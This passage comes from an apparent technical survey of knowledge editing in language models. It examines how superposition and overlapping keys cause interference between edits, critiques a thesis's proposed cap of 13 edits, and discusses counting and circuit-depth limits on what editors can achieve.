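The pentagon shows the errors that superposition can cause. Neighbouring directions overlap by $\cos 72° \approx 0.31$ and the others by $-0.81$. Suppose every direction has a squared length of 1.45 and every output has a bias of −0.45. When a single feature is present at full strength, the network outputs 1 for it and 0 for the other four. But when two non-neighbouring features are present together at full strength, the network outputs 0 for both of them and 0.45 for the absent feature between them.

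Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied how this limit scales in *Emergent phases of superposition*. They trained toy networks on 10,000 equally important features, with an average of 50 present at once. Narrow networks left some features with almost no representation. The width needed to represent every feature grows roughly as $E\log(m/E)$, where $m$ is the total number of features and $E$ is the average number present at once. Beyond that width, the error is inversely proportional to the width. Capacity therefore depends on the network's width and the statistics of its data, and an editing method that keeps the architecture can't change either.

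### The least possible overlap

For $m$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, with $m > d$, the Welch bound gives the smallest overlap that any arrangement can achieve. The proof is short. Put the dot products of all pairs into an $m \times m$ table. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $m$. At most $d$ of them are non-zero, so their squares add up to at least $m^2/d$, and this sum equals the sum of the squared entries of the table. Subtracting the $m$ diagonal entries and averaging over the remaining $m(m-1)$ gives

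$$\text{mean squared overlap} \;\geq\; \frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}, \qquad \max_{i\neq j}|u_i\cdot u_j| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{m-d}{d(m-1)}}.$$

The hidden state in Llama-2 7B has length $d = 4096$. With twice as many vectors ($m = 8192$), the largest overlap must be at least 0.011, which corresponds to an angle of about 89.4 degrees, so the vectors can still be nearly perpendicular. A million vectors would raise the bound only to 0.0156, because the bound approaches $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 1/64, as $m$ grows. A set of vectors can meet the bound exactly only if $m$ is at most $d(d+1)/2$, about 8.4 million here.

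An overlap this small is harmless on its own, but many of them add up. If 50 features are present at unit strength and each overlaps the same other feature by 1/64, with random signs, the noise on that feature is typically $\sqrt{50}/64$, or about 0.11.

There is some evidence that real language models operate in this regime. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the output matrices of models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion weights. An output matrix has one vector per token, so it must fit tens of thousands of vectors into a few thousand dimensions at most. The mean squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as one over the width, as the bound would suggest. However, tokens are only one kind of feature, and these vectors are not the keys that fact editors work with.

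### How an edit to one key reaches another

The group behind WilKE worked out what overlap does to a sequence of ROME edits. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, start from ROME's update and apply it $n$ times. If edit $i$ has key $k_i$ and target value $v_i$, the matrix after all the edits is

$$W_n = W_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \delta_i\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_i)^\top}{k_i^\top C^{-1}k_i}, \qquad \delta_i = v_i - W_{i-1}k_i.$$

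Here $\delta_i$ is the change that edit $i$ makes to its own output. Multiplying by the key $k_j$ of some other stored item gives the shift in that item's value:

$$W_nk_j - W_0k_j = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(k_i,k_j)\,\delta_i, \qquad p(k_i,k_j) = \frac{k_i^\top C^{-1}k_j}{k_i^\top C^{-1}k_i}.$$

If item $j$ is an edited fact, only later edits interfere with it, so the earliest edits get the most interference.

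The coefficient $p$ measures overlap after whitening, which multiplies every key by $C^{-1/2}$. Whitening shrinks the keys along directions where they are typically large and stretches them where they are typically small, so that as a group they spread equally in all directions. The edit leaves item $j$ unchanged if $p = 0$ and changes it as much as it changes the edited fact if $p = 1$.

Take a matrix that stores just two items, with keys $k_1 = (1, 0)$ and $k_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. Their ordinary overlap is 0.6, which looks bad for an editor. But

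$$C = \begin{pmatrix}1.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}k_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ -0.75\end{pmatrix},$$

and the dot product of $C^{-1}k_1$ with $k_2$ is $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$. Whitening has removed all the interference. An edit to the first item leaves the second exactly as it was.

Now add a third item with the key $k_3 = (0, 1)$. The lower right entry of $C$ rises to 1.64, and $C^{-1}k_1$ becomes $(0.82, -0.24)$. The coefficients are

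$$p(k_1,k_2) = \frac{0.30}{0.82} \approx 0.37, \qquad p(k_1,k_3) = \frac{-0.24}{0.82} \approx -0.29.$$

An edit of size $\delta$ to the first item therefore shifts the second by $0.37\delta$ and the third by $-0.29\delta$. The third item shifts even though its key is at right angles to the first item's key.

A cleverer formula would not help, because $k_2 = 0.6k_1 + 0.8k_3$. Every change $\Delta W$ to the matrix therefore satisfies

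$$\Delta Wk_2 = 0.6\,\Delta Wk_1 + 0.8\,\Delta Wk_3.$$

If an edit changes the first value by $\delta$, at least one of the other two must also change. Keeping the third fixed changes the second by $0.6\delta$, and keeping the second fixed changes the third by $-0.75\delta$. ROME's formula changes both by the amounts that minimize the sum of their squares. That sum is about $0.22\delta^2$, and no edit to this matrix that changes the first value by $\delta$ can make it smaller.

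More generally, interference becomes unavoidable once there are more keys than a key has entries. Up to that number, the keys can be linearly independent, and $C^{-1}$ then removes all interference, however much the keys overlap. Keys in Llama-2 7B have 11,008 entries, so one matrix could in principle hold 11,008 facts, and an edit could change any one of them without affecting the others.

Past that point, the Welch bound applies again. Suppose $C$ is computed from exactly $m$ stored keys with $d$ entries each, and the keys span all $d$ dimensions. The matrix $H = K^\top C^{-1}K$ then equals its own square, and its diagonal adds up to $d$. For an edit to item $i$, the squares of $p$ over all the other items add up to $1/H_{ii} - 1$. Since $H_{ii}$ averages $d/m$, the mean of $p^2$ over all pairs is at least $(m-d)/(d(m-1))$, the same expression as before. For a million facts in one Llama-2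 matrix, the root-mean-square $p$ would be at least 0.0095.

### Measured overlaps in real models

Hu and colleagues computed $p$ for every pair among 128 facts from CounterFact, in every layer of 11 models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. They chose facts that all 11 models could complete correctly and estimated $C$ from Wikipedia text. They found overlap in every layer of every model. Most values of $p$ were close to zero, with a long tail of larger ones.

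Larger models seem to have less overlap. In the first layer, the twentieth-largest value of $p$ was 0.61 in GPT-2 Small, 0.53 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.35 in GPT-2 Large and 0.07 in GPT-J. To measure the trend across all layers, Hu and colleagues used kurtosis, which measures how sharply a distribution peaks and how heavy its tails are. Kurtosis tended to rise with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families, which they interpreted as weaker superposition.

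Kurtosis is a poor measure for this purpose because multiplying every overlap by ten would leave it unchanged. It also rises when a few pairs overlap completely and the rest hardly at all, as in GPT-J, where seven pairs of facts had $p = 1.00$ and the next pair had 0.13.

The seven pairs include Vladimir Mayakovsky with Vladimir Bukovsky, Pierre Trabaud with Patrick Rambaud, and "Mac OS X 10.1" with "Windows 8.1". The names in each pair seem to end in the same token, and the keys came from the last token of the subject. In GPT-J, attention runs alongside the MLP block in each layer instead of before it, so the first MLP block receives only the current token. Two names with the same last token therefore have identical keys there, regardless of what the model has learned about them. This explanation is simpler than Hu and colleagues' conclusion that the model treats closely related knowledge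 alike.

Hu and colleagues point out that an edit to that layer that changed Mayakovsky's native language to French would also change Bukovsky's. This overlap doesn't come from a shortage of space, and an editor can avoid it by working in a later layer, where attention has already brought in the rest of the name.

Some overlap is also desirable. One of the seven pairs is "University of Washington is based in Seattle" and "University of Washington is located in Seattle", which state the same fact, so an edit to one should change the other. If $p$ were zero for every pair of prompts, no edit would carry over to a paraphrase.

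### Is superposition the fundamental reason that editing fails?

Hu and colleagues argue that superposition fundamentally limits editing. According to them, editing would be lossless if the whitened keys were all at right angles, but in real models they are not, and the resulting interference builds up until the model fails. The algebra supports the first part of this argument, because an editor restricted to one matrix cannot have perfect locality when that matrix stores more facts than it has independent keys. But a lossy edit can still succeed, and the conclusion that the model eventually fails depends on several assumptions.

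One is that the editor doesn't account for its earlier edits. In the derivation, $C$ stays fixed at its Wikipedia estimate, so nothing protects the keys of those edits. History-aware editors protect these keys and keep working far longer.

Hu and colleagues also say that interference accumulates linearly, but they found that $p$ averages about zero. Growth would be linear if the shifts all pointed the same way. If the edits are unrelated, positive and negative shifts partly cancel, and the total grows as the square root of the number of edits. With edits of equal size and a $p$ of magnitude 0.0095, shifts in one direction would add up to a full $\delta$ after about 105 edits, while shifts in random directions would take about 11,000.

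A shift in a stored value doesn't necessarily change the model's answer. The model gives each possible next token a score, and the answer stays the same until another token's score exceeds the highest one. When Hu and colleagues kept editing GPT-J with ROME, its confidence in unrelated facts declined progressively before the model forgot them. This kind of interference narrows the gap between the top two scores, and that gap may be large for a well-known fact.

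The best way to test whether overlap in the network caused the collapse is to hold the network fixed and change the editor. Different editors fail at different points, whereas they should fail at about the same point if overlap were the cause. The studies that compare them suggest other causes.

One of these causes is that editors make $\delta$ larger than necessary. The shift in an unrelated item is the product of $p$ and $\delta$, and an editor has some control over $\delta$. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul et al., 2025) found that the search for a target value usually continues long after the new answer has become the model's most probable one. The unedited Llama-3-8B assigned an average probability of 0.49 to facts it could already recall, compared with 0.75 for facts edited in with AlphaEdit and 0.99 for facts edited in with EMMET,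 a batch version of ROME. With the same starting network, stopping the search as soon as the new answer became the most probable one raised AlphaEdit's success rate after 10,000 edits from 72.7% to 88.4%, by CounterFact's lenient scoring rule.

Another cause is runaway growth of the edited matrix. Gupta and colleagues found that its norm grew to more than ten times the original under MEMIT and about twice the original under AlphaEdit. A larger matrix produces larger outputs, which outweigh the other layers' contributions. With a penalty on this growth as well as the early stop, they made 10,000 edits without loss on six tests of general ability. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) reports that the norm rose from 106 to 20,947 in an unprotected run. Its method, REVIVE, restrained the growth by keeping edits from disturbing the matrix's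 strongest directions.

*More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the result that is hardest to reconcile with the claim. The paper studies UltraEdit and other editors that use the same running rescaling. In one experiment on Llama-3-8B, the second half of a long sequence of edits was made both on its own and after the first half. The later edits worked better when the earlier ones had come first. If accumulated interference governed the outcome, the earlier edits should have made the later ones work worse.

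Ma and colleagues' explanation is that early edits improve the estimates of the gradients' mean and spread, so the editor scales later updates more accurately. They also proved that, with this scaling, successive updates become closer to perpendicular and stay limited in size. The proof assumes that all the edits come from one distribution and that the gradient statistics drift less and less as editing continues. A stream of edits that kept changing subject might violate the first assumption, and they could check the second only indirectly.

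Superposition therefore sets a minimum disturbance for each edit, but the edits in the early collapses caused far more disturbance than that. The minimum could still matter for very long runs of edits, or for small models with many facts per dimension. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims a cap of about 13 edits and bases its proof on superposition. The next section examines that proof.

### Interference weights

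Superposition also makes it harder to choose what to edit. When features share space, the connections between them share it too, and some connections exist only as by-products of this sharing. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these interference weights.

The pentagon network needs only five connections, one to copy each feature to its own output. But the product $F^\top F$, which gives the effective connection from every feature to every output, has 25 entries. The other 20 equal 0.45 or −1.17 and serve no purpose. They are nonzero because five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. Researchers call effective connections like these virtual weights because the network stores only the smaller matrices that are multiplied to produce them.

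Olah and colleagues offer two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, roughly the value it would have if features didn't have to share space. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it lowers the network's loss or leaves it unchanged. The definitions can conflict, because a weight may be larger than its ideal value even though removing it would raise the loss.

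In the simplest toy networks, an editor can nearly separate real weights from interference weights by ignoring the small ones. But when Olah and colleagues trained a network to imitate a more complicated circuit, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, they found real and interference weights of the same size. They describe their results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) has since reproduced the basic behaviour in a toy network with a 128-by-128 matrix of virtual weights.

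In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson describe the first clear case of interference weights in a trained language model. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and expanded it into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. After "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts a final "E". But the largest direct connection from the last token, "IN", goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data.

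They scored virtual weights in two ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when someone removes the weight, as in the second definition above. It is the more direct measure, but computing it for every weight is expensive even in a model this small. Effectiveness is a cheaper estimate of how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_q(a)\right].$$

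Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to the score of each possible next token, and the variance uses the model's output probabilities $q$. A weight that raises the score of a token with almost no chance of appearing has almost no effectiveness, no matter how large it is. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from "IN", and its small effect was harmful. Ranking by effectiveness instead of size moved "E" to second place.

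Size also misleads because large weights can cancel each other. One feature in the model responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Position affects this feature both directly and through attention, and the two contributions add up to a nearly constant amount. Deleting a large position weight would leave the other contribution with nothing to cancel it. Sometimes, though, the largest weights do show what a feature responds to. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on pieces of Chinese characters.

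Most connections in the model have little effect on its loss. Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats (it was about 3.3 nats at the end of training), and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. This is mildly encouraging for editors, because much of the stray interference from an edit may fall on connections that have little effect. However, the result holds only for text like the training data. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help to cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network go wrong, and these connections could matter a great deal on such inputs.

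Many connections still remain. In a random sample, 47.6% of virtual weights had positive average helpfulness, which would mean well over 100 million such weights in a model with 2.9 million stored numbers. Turner and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from describing the model by its tokens and features, and that another way of dividing it up would leave far fewer connections.

Even after finding an interference weight, an editor may not be able to remove it. Turner and colleagues deleted virtual weights from the expanded model, and they note that no equivalent edit to the original model exists. For example, the direct path from input tokens to output tokens has 16.8 million connections (4,096 × 4,096), but the model computes them all from 2.1 million stored numbers. So to weaken the link from "IN" to "utions", an editor has to change the vector for one of those two tokens, which also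 takes part in thousands of other links. The crowding is severe in this model, since 4,096 vectors in 256 dimensions must overlap by at least 0.06, over five times the figure for 8,192 vectors in 4,096 dimensions.

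## Which impossibility arguments hold for every editor?

Suppose an editor may change a single matrix $W$ and must keep its output exactly the same for a list of protected keys. If the protected keys span the input space, so that every possible key is a weighted sum of them, the editor can't change anything. To see why, write the key of the fact to be edited as $k = \sum_j c_j k_j$, where the $k_j$ are the protected keys. Then

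$$\Delta W k = \sum_j c_j\,\Delta W k_j = 0.$$

The proof doesn't depend on how the editor chose $\Delta W$, so it holds for every editor that works under these conditions.

Real models easily meet the spanning condition. A key usually has four times as many entries as the hidden state, so a key in GPT2-XL has 6,400. *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation* (2025) points out that 6,400 independent keys are therefore enough to span the space. Ordinary text supplies far more keys than that, so AlphaEdit has to use an approximate null space.

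The demand for exactly equal outputs does most of the work in this argument. If the editor may shift each protected output by up to $\varepsilon$, it can shift the edited output by as much as

$$\varepsilon \,\min_c \sum_j |c_j|,$$

where the minimum runs over all ways of writing $k$ as a weighted sum of protected keys. Take the three keys from the last section's example, with $(1, 0)$ to be edited and $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0, 1)$ protected. The edited key equals 1.67 times the first protected key minus 1.33 times the second, and the sizes of these coefficients add up to 3. An edit of size $\delta$ must therefore shift at least one of the other outputs by $\delta/3$, and the right edit shifts neither by more. The model's answers may well survive that.

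The argument also covers only edits to a single matrix. An editor that can change two matrices has more options, such as the neuron swaps described earlier, which leave the network's outputs unchanged.

### A proposed cap of 13 edits

Dongxin Guo argues in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* that superposition limits how many edits a model can take before unrelated knowledge degrades. Guo claims that the way this limit grows with the model's width is "not a contingent property of any particular editing method".

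The theorem concerns a square matrix with $d$ rows that stores $n$ features. Feature $i$ has a key $w_i$ of length one and a value $v_i$, and the ratio $\alpha = n/d$ is greater than one. Guo assumes that the keys are nearly at right angles, with $|w_i \cdot w_j| \leq c/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $c$. The edit must change the output for $w_i$ by exactly $v_i' - v_i$, which Guo calls perfect generalisation. The theorem states that the average shift in the output for the other features is then at least

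$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{d}}\,\|v_i' - v_i\|\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right).$$

The proof starts from the smallest change that makes the edit, $(v_i' - v_i)w_i^\top$. This shifts the output for $w_j$ by $(v_i' - v_i)(w_i \cdot w_j)$, or about $c/\sqrt{d}$ of the size of the edit. The editor can add a correction that cancels some of these shifts and leaves the edited feature unchanged. Cancelling all of them requires satisfying $n - 1$ conditions with only $d - 1$ free numbers in each row, which is generally impossible when $n > d$. Guo concludes that $n - d$ features, a share of about $1 - 1/\alpha$, keep their full shift.

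To get from one edit to a cap, Guo adds up the shifts from $K$ edits of typical size $\eta$ and asks when the total exceeds a tolerance $\tau$. The answer is

$$K^* = \frac{\tau\sqrt{d}}{c\,\eta\,(1 - 1/\alpha)}.$$

For Llama-2 7B, Guo uses $d = 4096$, $\alpha = 2.1$, $c = 1.10$, $\eta = 0.87$ and $\tau = 0.1$, which gives

$$K^* = \frac{0.1 \times 64}{1.10 \times 0.87 \times 0.524} \approx 12.8.$$

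Guo's advice is to fine-tune the model again instead of making a fourteenth edit.

The formula fits the thesis's own measurements well. It predicts caps of 4.7 edits for GPT-2 Small (Guo observed 5), 6.2 for GPT-2 Medium (6), 9.1 for Pythia-1.4B (9) and 12.8 for Llama-2 7B (13). Llama-2 7B is four times as wide as GPT-2 Medium, and its observed cap is about twice as high, as a square-root law predicts. The absolute numbers are weaker evidence for the formula, because Guo calibrated $\tau$ to the point where models measurably begin to lose facts. Values of $\tau$ between 0.05 and 0.15 give caps between 6 and 19.

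The table gives Guo's results for Llama-2 7B. Retention is measured on 5,000 facts from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Edits | ROME success | ROME retention | MEMIT success | MEMIT retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 99.4% |
| 10 | 94.3% | 90.8% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| 15 | 90.7% | 84.1% | 92.8% | 90.4% |
| 25 | 84.9% | 74.3% | 89.2% | 83.7% |
| 50 | 76.2% | 58.1% | 84.1% | 72.9% |

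Retention falls steadily, with no abrupt change at 13 edits. For ROME, that cap is roughly where retention drops below 90%. For MEMIT, which changed three layers, the theoretical cap triples to 38. Guo reports an observed value of about 25, but in the table retention drops below 90% soon after 15 edits.

### Problems in the proof

The theorem assumes an upper limit on overlap, set by the constant $c$, and derives a lower limit on interference that increases with $c$. This can't be right, because keys that satisfy the assumption with $c = 1.10$ also satisfy it with $c = 11$, which would guarantee ten times as much interference from the same edit to the same keys. The proof avoids this problem only by treating the overlaps as random numbers with variance $1/d$. In that case $c$ should be $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, which raises the cap to about 18.

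The basic claim that each edit causes some interference holds without assuming any randomness. With Guo's $n$ and $d$, the algebra in the last section gives a root-mean-square shift, averaged over the choice of edited feature, of at least 1.1% of the size of the edit. Guo gives an average shift of 0.9%.

The step from one edit to many has the same weakness as Hu and colleagues' argument in the last section. The proof itself has the variance of the total shift growing in proportion to $K$, so the typical total grows only as $\sqrt{K}$ and reaches the tolerance after

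$$K \approx \frac{\tau^2 d}{c^2\eta^2(1 - 1/\alpha)} \approx 85$$

edits instead of 13. The proof also uses Markov's inequality, which limits how likely a large total is. It can't show that a large total has to occur.

The value of $d$ is questionable too. Guo uses the length of the hidden state, 4,096, but the keys that ROME works with have 11,008 entries. Guo's ratio of 2.1 implies about 8,600 features, which is fewer than 11,008, so an edit could avoid all interference. The real matrix probably has to handle many more than 8,600 different keys, so some limit remains, but the formula doesn't give its value.

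### What happens with a different editor

Even if one accepts the proof for ROME, other editors break its assumptions.

An editor may tolerate small errors, since a small shift need not change the answer. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, measure how much room there is by a fact's margin, the score of the right answer minus the score of a competing one. For an MLP block that they constructed by formula, with random keys and values, the smallest margin is at least

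$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{Md}},$$

where $F$ is the number of facts, $M$ the number of hidden neurons, $d$ the width and $C$ a constant. The second term is the interference. It is there from the beginning, but every fact remains correct until it uses up the whole margin. Inside a transformer the margin has to stay well above zero, because attention passes the block slightly noisy keys.

Stopping the search for a target value early, as described in the last section, also makes $\eta$ smaller, and halving $\eta$ doubles Guo's cap.

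Guo's sum treats the edits as independent, but an editor can coordinate them. Any number of edits changes the matrix by a single total $\Delta W$, which the editor can choose with all the edits in mind. BetaEdit does some of this by keeping a record of earlier keys. Garcia and colleagues replace an entire MLP block with one built for the whole revised set of facts. In small test transformers, they changed 10% of the facts almost perfectly, without side effects on the rest, while the scores of earlier editors fell to as little as 30%. Their method needs a complete list of the facts in the block, which they had because they made up the facts. It can't be applied to a large language model because nobody has such a list for one.

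Changing several layers undermines the assumption that keys stay fixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that MEMIT has to recompute the later keys after each layer it changes. The disturbances from different layers can add up or cancel, and a theorem about one matrix can't determine which. MEMIT's poor performance relative to the predicted cap of 38 suggests that they partly add up in practice.

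An editor can also change the keys by editing weights upstream, for example in the first matrix of the MLP block. Suppose it makes one neuron respond only to "Watts Humphrey". The non-linear function allows this, since a neuron with a high enough threshold outputs zero for every other input. Only this fact then uses that neuron's entry in the key, so changing the weights that lead out of the neuron affects no other fact. However, the edit takes over a neuron that, in a trained network, probably had other uses.

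Guo discusses three editors from 2025 that make far more than 13 edits and argues that each relaxes one of the theorem's conditions. NeuralDB looks facts up in an external memory, Latent Knowledge Scalpel works with disentangled concepts, and LyapLock constrains its updates in a way that falls outside the theorem's tolerance regime. The argument is fair for NeuralDB, which doesn't store the edits in the weights. But if a better rule for updating the weights is enough to exceed the cap, as with LyapLock, then the cap comes from current tools. Guo's figures also support this, since rank-ten edits raised the observed cap on Llama-2 7B from 13 to 89.

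BetaEdit's 10,000 edits and UltraEdit's 2 million make a universal cap of 13 seem unlikely, but they don't directly refute Guo's number because the metrics differ. BetaEdit lost more than half its score on unrelated questions, so it might fail a 90% retention test well before 10,000 edits. A direct test would run both editors on Llama-2 7B and count how many of Guo's 5,000 TriviaQA facts the model retains.

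In a stress test of 10,000 edits, *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) found a clear threshold at which the editor AlphaEdit degrades. It adds that the threshold might change with the batch size or the order of edits, in which case the network alone does not determine it.

### How many features a network can compute

Counting arguments give firmer limits. If a network's weights take up $B$ bits, there are at most $2^B$ different settings, so the network can compute at most $2^B$ different functions. To be able to compute any of $N$ different functions, it needs at least $\log_2 N$ bits of weights, regardless of who or what chooses them.

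Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, apply a counting argument to networks that compute new features from old ones. In their main example, each of $m'$ output features is true when two particular input features are both true, such as "the text is in French" and "the topic is food". A task specifies which pair goes with which output. The logarithm of the number of possible tasks is on the order of $m' \log m'$, so the weights need at least that many bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the network needs at least on the order of $m' \log m'$ weights.

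A network with $n$ neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers has on the order of $n^2$ weights. It can therefore compute at most

$$m' = O\!\left(\frac{n^2}{\log n}\right)$$

features. The proof makes no assumptions about the activation function or the wiring. It also works if the network gives wrong outputs on a fixed share of inputs, as long as the class contains enough tasks that differ on more than twice that share. A network with so few errors can't pass for two of those tasks at once, so each still needs its own setting of the weights.

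In a related task, an editor has to make one matrix with 4,096 rows and columns reorder features in any way somebody might specify. At 16 bits per weight, the matrix holds about 268 million bits. There are $m!$ ways to reorder $m$ features, and $\log_2(m!)$ reaches 268 million at about $m = 12$ million, so no editor could make this matrix carry out every possible reordering of 13 million features.

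Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit, computing $m'$ features with on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons. An earlier construction by Hänni and colleagues computes only about $d^{3/2}$ features at width $d$. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) attributes Adler and Shavit's higher capacity to thresholding after every stage, which removes the accumulated noise. At a width of 4,096, ignoring unknown constants, $d^{3/2}$ is about 262,000 and $d^2/\log_2 d$ is about 1.4 million.

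These figures are for computing features. A network can represent many more features than it can compute, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with its width. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, counts represented and computed features separately, and adds a third count for features that a later layer can read out together. It also warns that researchers choose how many features a dictionary extracted from a model will have. Finding 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet therefore doesn't show how close that model is to any limit.

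The lower bound applies to nearly all, but not all, tasks in a class. Reversing the order of a million features takes a very short description, but a random reordering takes about 18.5 million bits. The bound also assumes that the order of the outputs matters, and it is looser when order doesn't matter. Most importantly for editing, it doesn't restrict a single change to a network with spare capacity. It becomes relevant when somebody keeps adding arbitrary new features.

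### How many facts fit

The same counting argument applies to facts. Suppose a model must be able to store any assignment of $V$ possible answers to $F$ questions. There are $V^F$ assignments, so the model needs at least $F\log_2 V$ bits. Garcia and colleagues state this lower bound for every kind of model and show that their constructed MLP blocks come within a constant factor of it when the keys and values are random.

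Two studies measured how many bits a weight holds in practice. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so any success at predicting them must come from memory. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) used the same method for LoRA adapters, which are trainable low-rank changes to a frozen model. Each of their sequences had 64 tokens from a list of 2,048, so it took 704 bits to write down. If a trained model needed only 300 bits to encode the sequence, they counted the other 404 as memorized. They then increased the number of sequences until the total number of memorized bits stopped growing.

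*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight for whole models. The lower figure comes from Allen-Zhu and Li's work on made-up facts.

| What was trained | Bits per trained weight | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, on made-up facts | about 2 | Allen-Zhu and Li |
| GPT-style models, from scratch | about 3.6 | Morris and colleagues |
| All weights of a small model | 3.95 | Tan and colleagues |
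| Rank-16 adapter, all matrices | 3.40 | Tan and colleagues |
| Rank-1 adapter, all matrices | 2.39 | Tan and colleagues |
| Rank-8 adapter, attention only | 2.03 | Tan and colleagues |

Tan and colleagues ran these tests on a model with only 2.2 million weights. Their measurements were still rising by a few percent each time they doubled the training time. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion weights stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits per weight.

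A model with 8 billion weights can hold 16 billion bits at 2 bits per weight, or 28.8 billion at 3.6. The made-up biographies in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) contain about 47.6 bits each, not counting the person's name, so the model could store about 336 million of them at the lower rate. UltraEdit's longest run, of 2 million edits, was far below the model's capacity. If each edit picks one answer from a million possibilities, the edits carry about 40 million bits in total, a quarter of one percent of the 16 billion bits available at the lower rate.

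This also makes it unlikely that Guo's cap reflects a shortage of space. A rank-one change to the MLP matrix in Llama-2 7B has 15,104 numbers. At 2.39 bits each, they could hold about 36,000 bits, whereas a ROME edit stores one fact.

A model may have little spare capacity, though. Morris and colleagues found that models memorize until they are full and only then begin to generalize, so a model trained on far more data than it can hold is probably full. An added fact then has to displace something else. Replacing a fact keeps the number of questions and answers the same, so it takes no more space unless the edit breaks a pattern. For example, a model can store the native languages of many French people as one rule, but if an edit makes one of them a native speaker of Finnish, the model needs extra space to store that exception.

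The measured rates describe what gradient descent achieved, so they are not strict limits on every editor. The proven limit is the number of bits used to store each weight, typically 16. For the 8-billion-weight model, the total is 128 billion bits, and nobody has shown how to use most of them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that memorizing all of Wikidata in 100 passes over the data would take about a trillion weights. That estimate also depends on the training procedure, and an efficient editor might need fewer.

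### What fixed depth rules out

A network with 32 layers carries out 32 rounds of computation before it produces a token, whatever its weights are. Some tasks seem to need a number of successive steps that grows with the input. One example is working out where each of five cups ends up after a long list of swaps. Following the list in order takes one step per swap. Combining swaps in pairs reduces this to a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the list's length, but that number still exceeds any fixed depth once the list is long enough.

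Theorists study what a transformer can compute in one forward pass by comparing it to threshold circuits, whose gates output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs exceeds some value. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the length of the input. Under common assumptions about numerical precision, one forward pass of a transformer falls within TC⁰. No editor can therefore make a transformer of fixed depth and polynomial size solve a problem outside TC⁰ in a single pass for inputs of every length.

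This limit on single passes depends on the conjecture that the cup problem lies outside TC⁰, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), proving super-polynomial lower bounds against general TC⁰ circuits is a central open problem, and strong bounds are missing even for circuits with three layers. AI systems have recently proved several famous lower bounds, but none of the November 2026 results listed in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) concerns TC⁰. Those results include a lower bound for matrix multiplication and the separation of VP from VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem.

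*The Deterministic Horizon* also claims that reasoning depth has a ceiling no training can move, which it estimates at 19 to 31 steps across twelve architectures. Its unconditional circuit result covers constant-depth circuits that can count modulo a prime. These are weaker than threshold circuits, so the result doesn't settle what a transformer can do.

A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, and the next token requires another pass through all the layers. A 32-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens goes through 32,000 layers in sequence. It can track the cups by writing down their positions after every swap. Writing out the steps also helps with facts that follow from an edit. To say where Watts Humphrey lived as a student in a single pass, the network has to recall the university early enough for a later layer to look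 up the city. If the model writes "University of Michigan" first, it can start looking up the city from the first layer of a new pass.

*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) proves that a TC⁰ model remains within TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only logarithmically with the input's length. So few steps allow only a polynomial number of possible transcripts, so a circuit can check them all in parallel. It tests whether the model would have written each token and whether the transcript ends in acceptance, which adds only two layers. With two symbols, ten steps allow 1,024 transcripts, but 100 steps allow about $10^{30}$, far too many to check this way. The proof doesn't establish how long a chain must be before it adds power.

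An editor therefore can't add sequential steps to a single forward pass, but it may be able to make the model write out the intermediate steps it needs.

### Adding weights or using an outside memory

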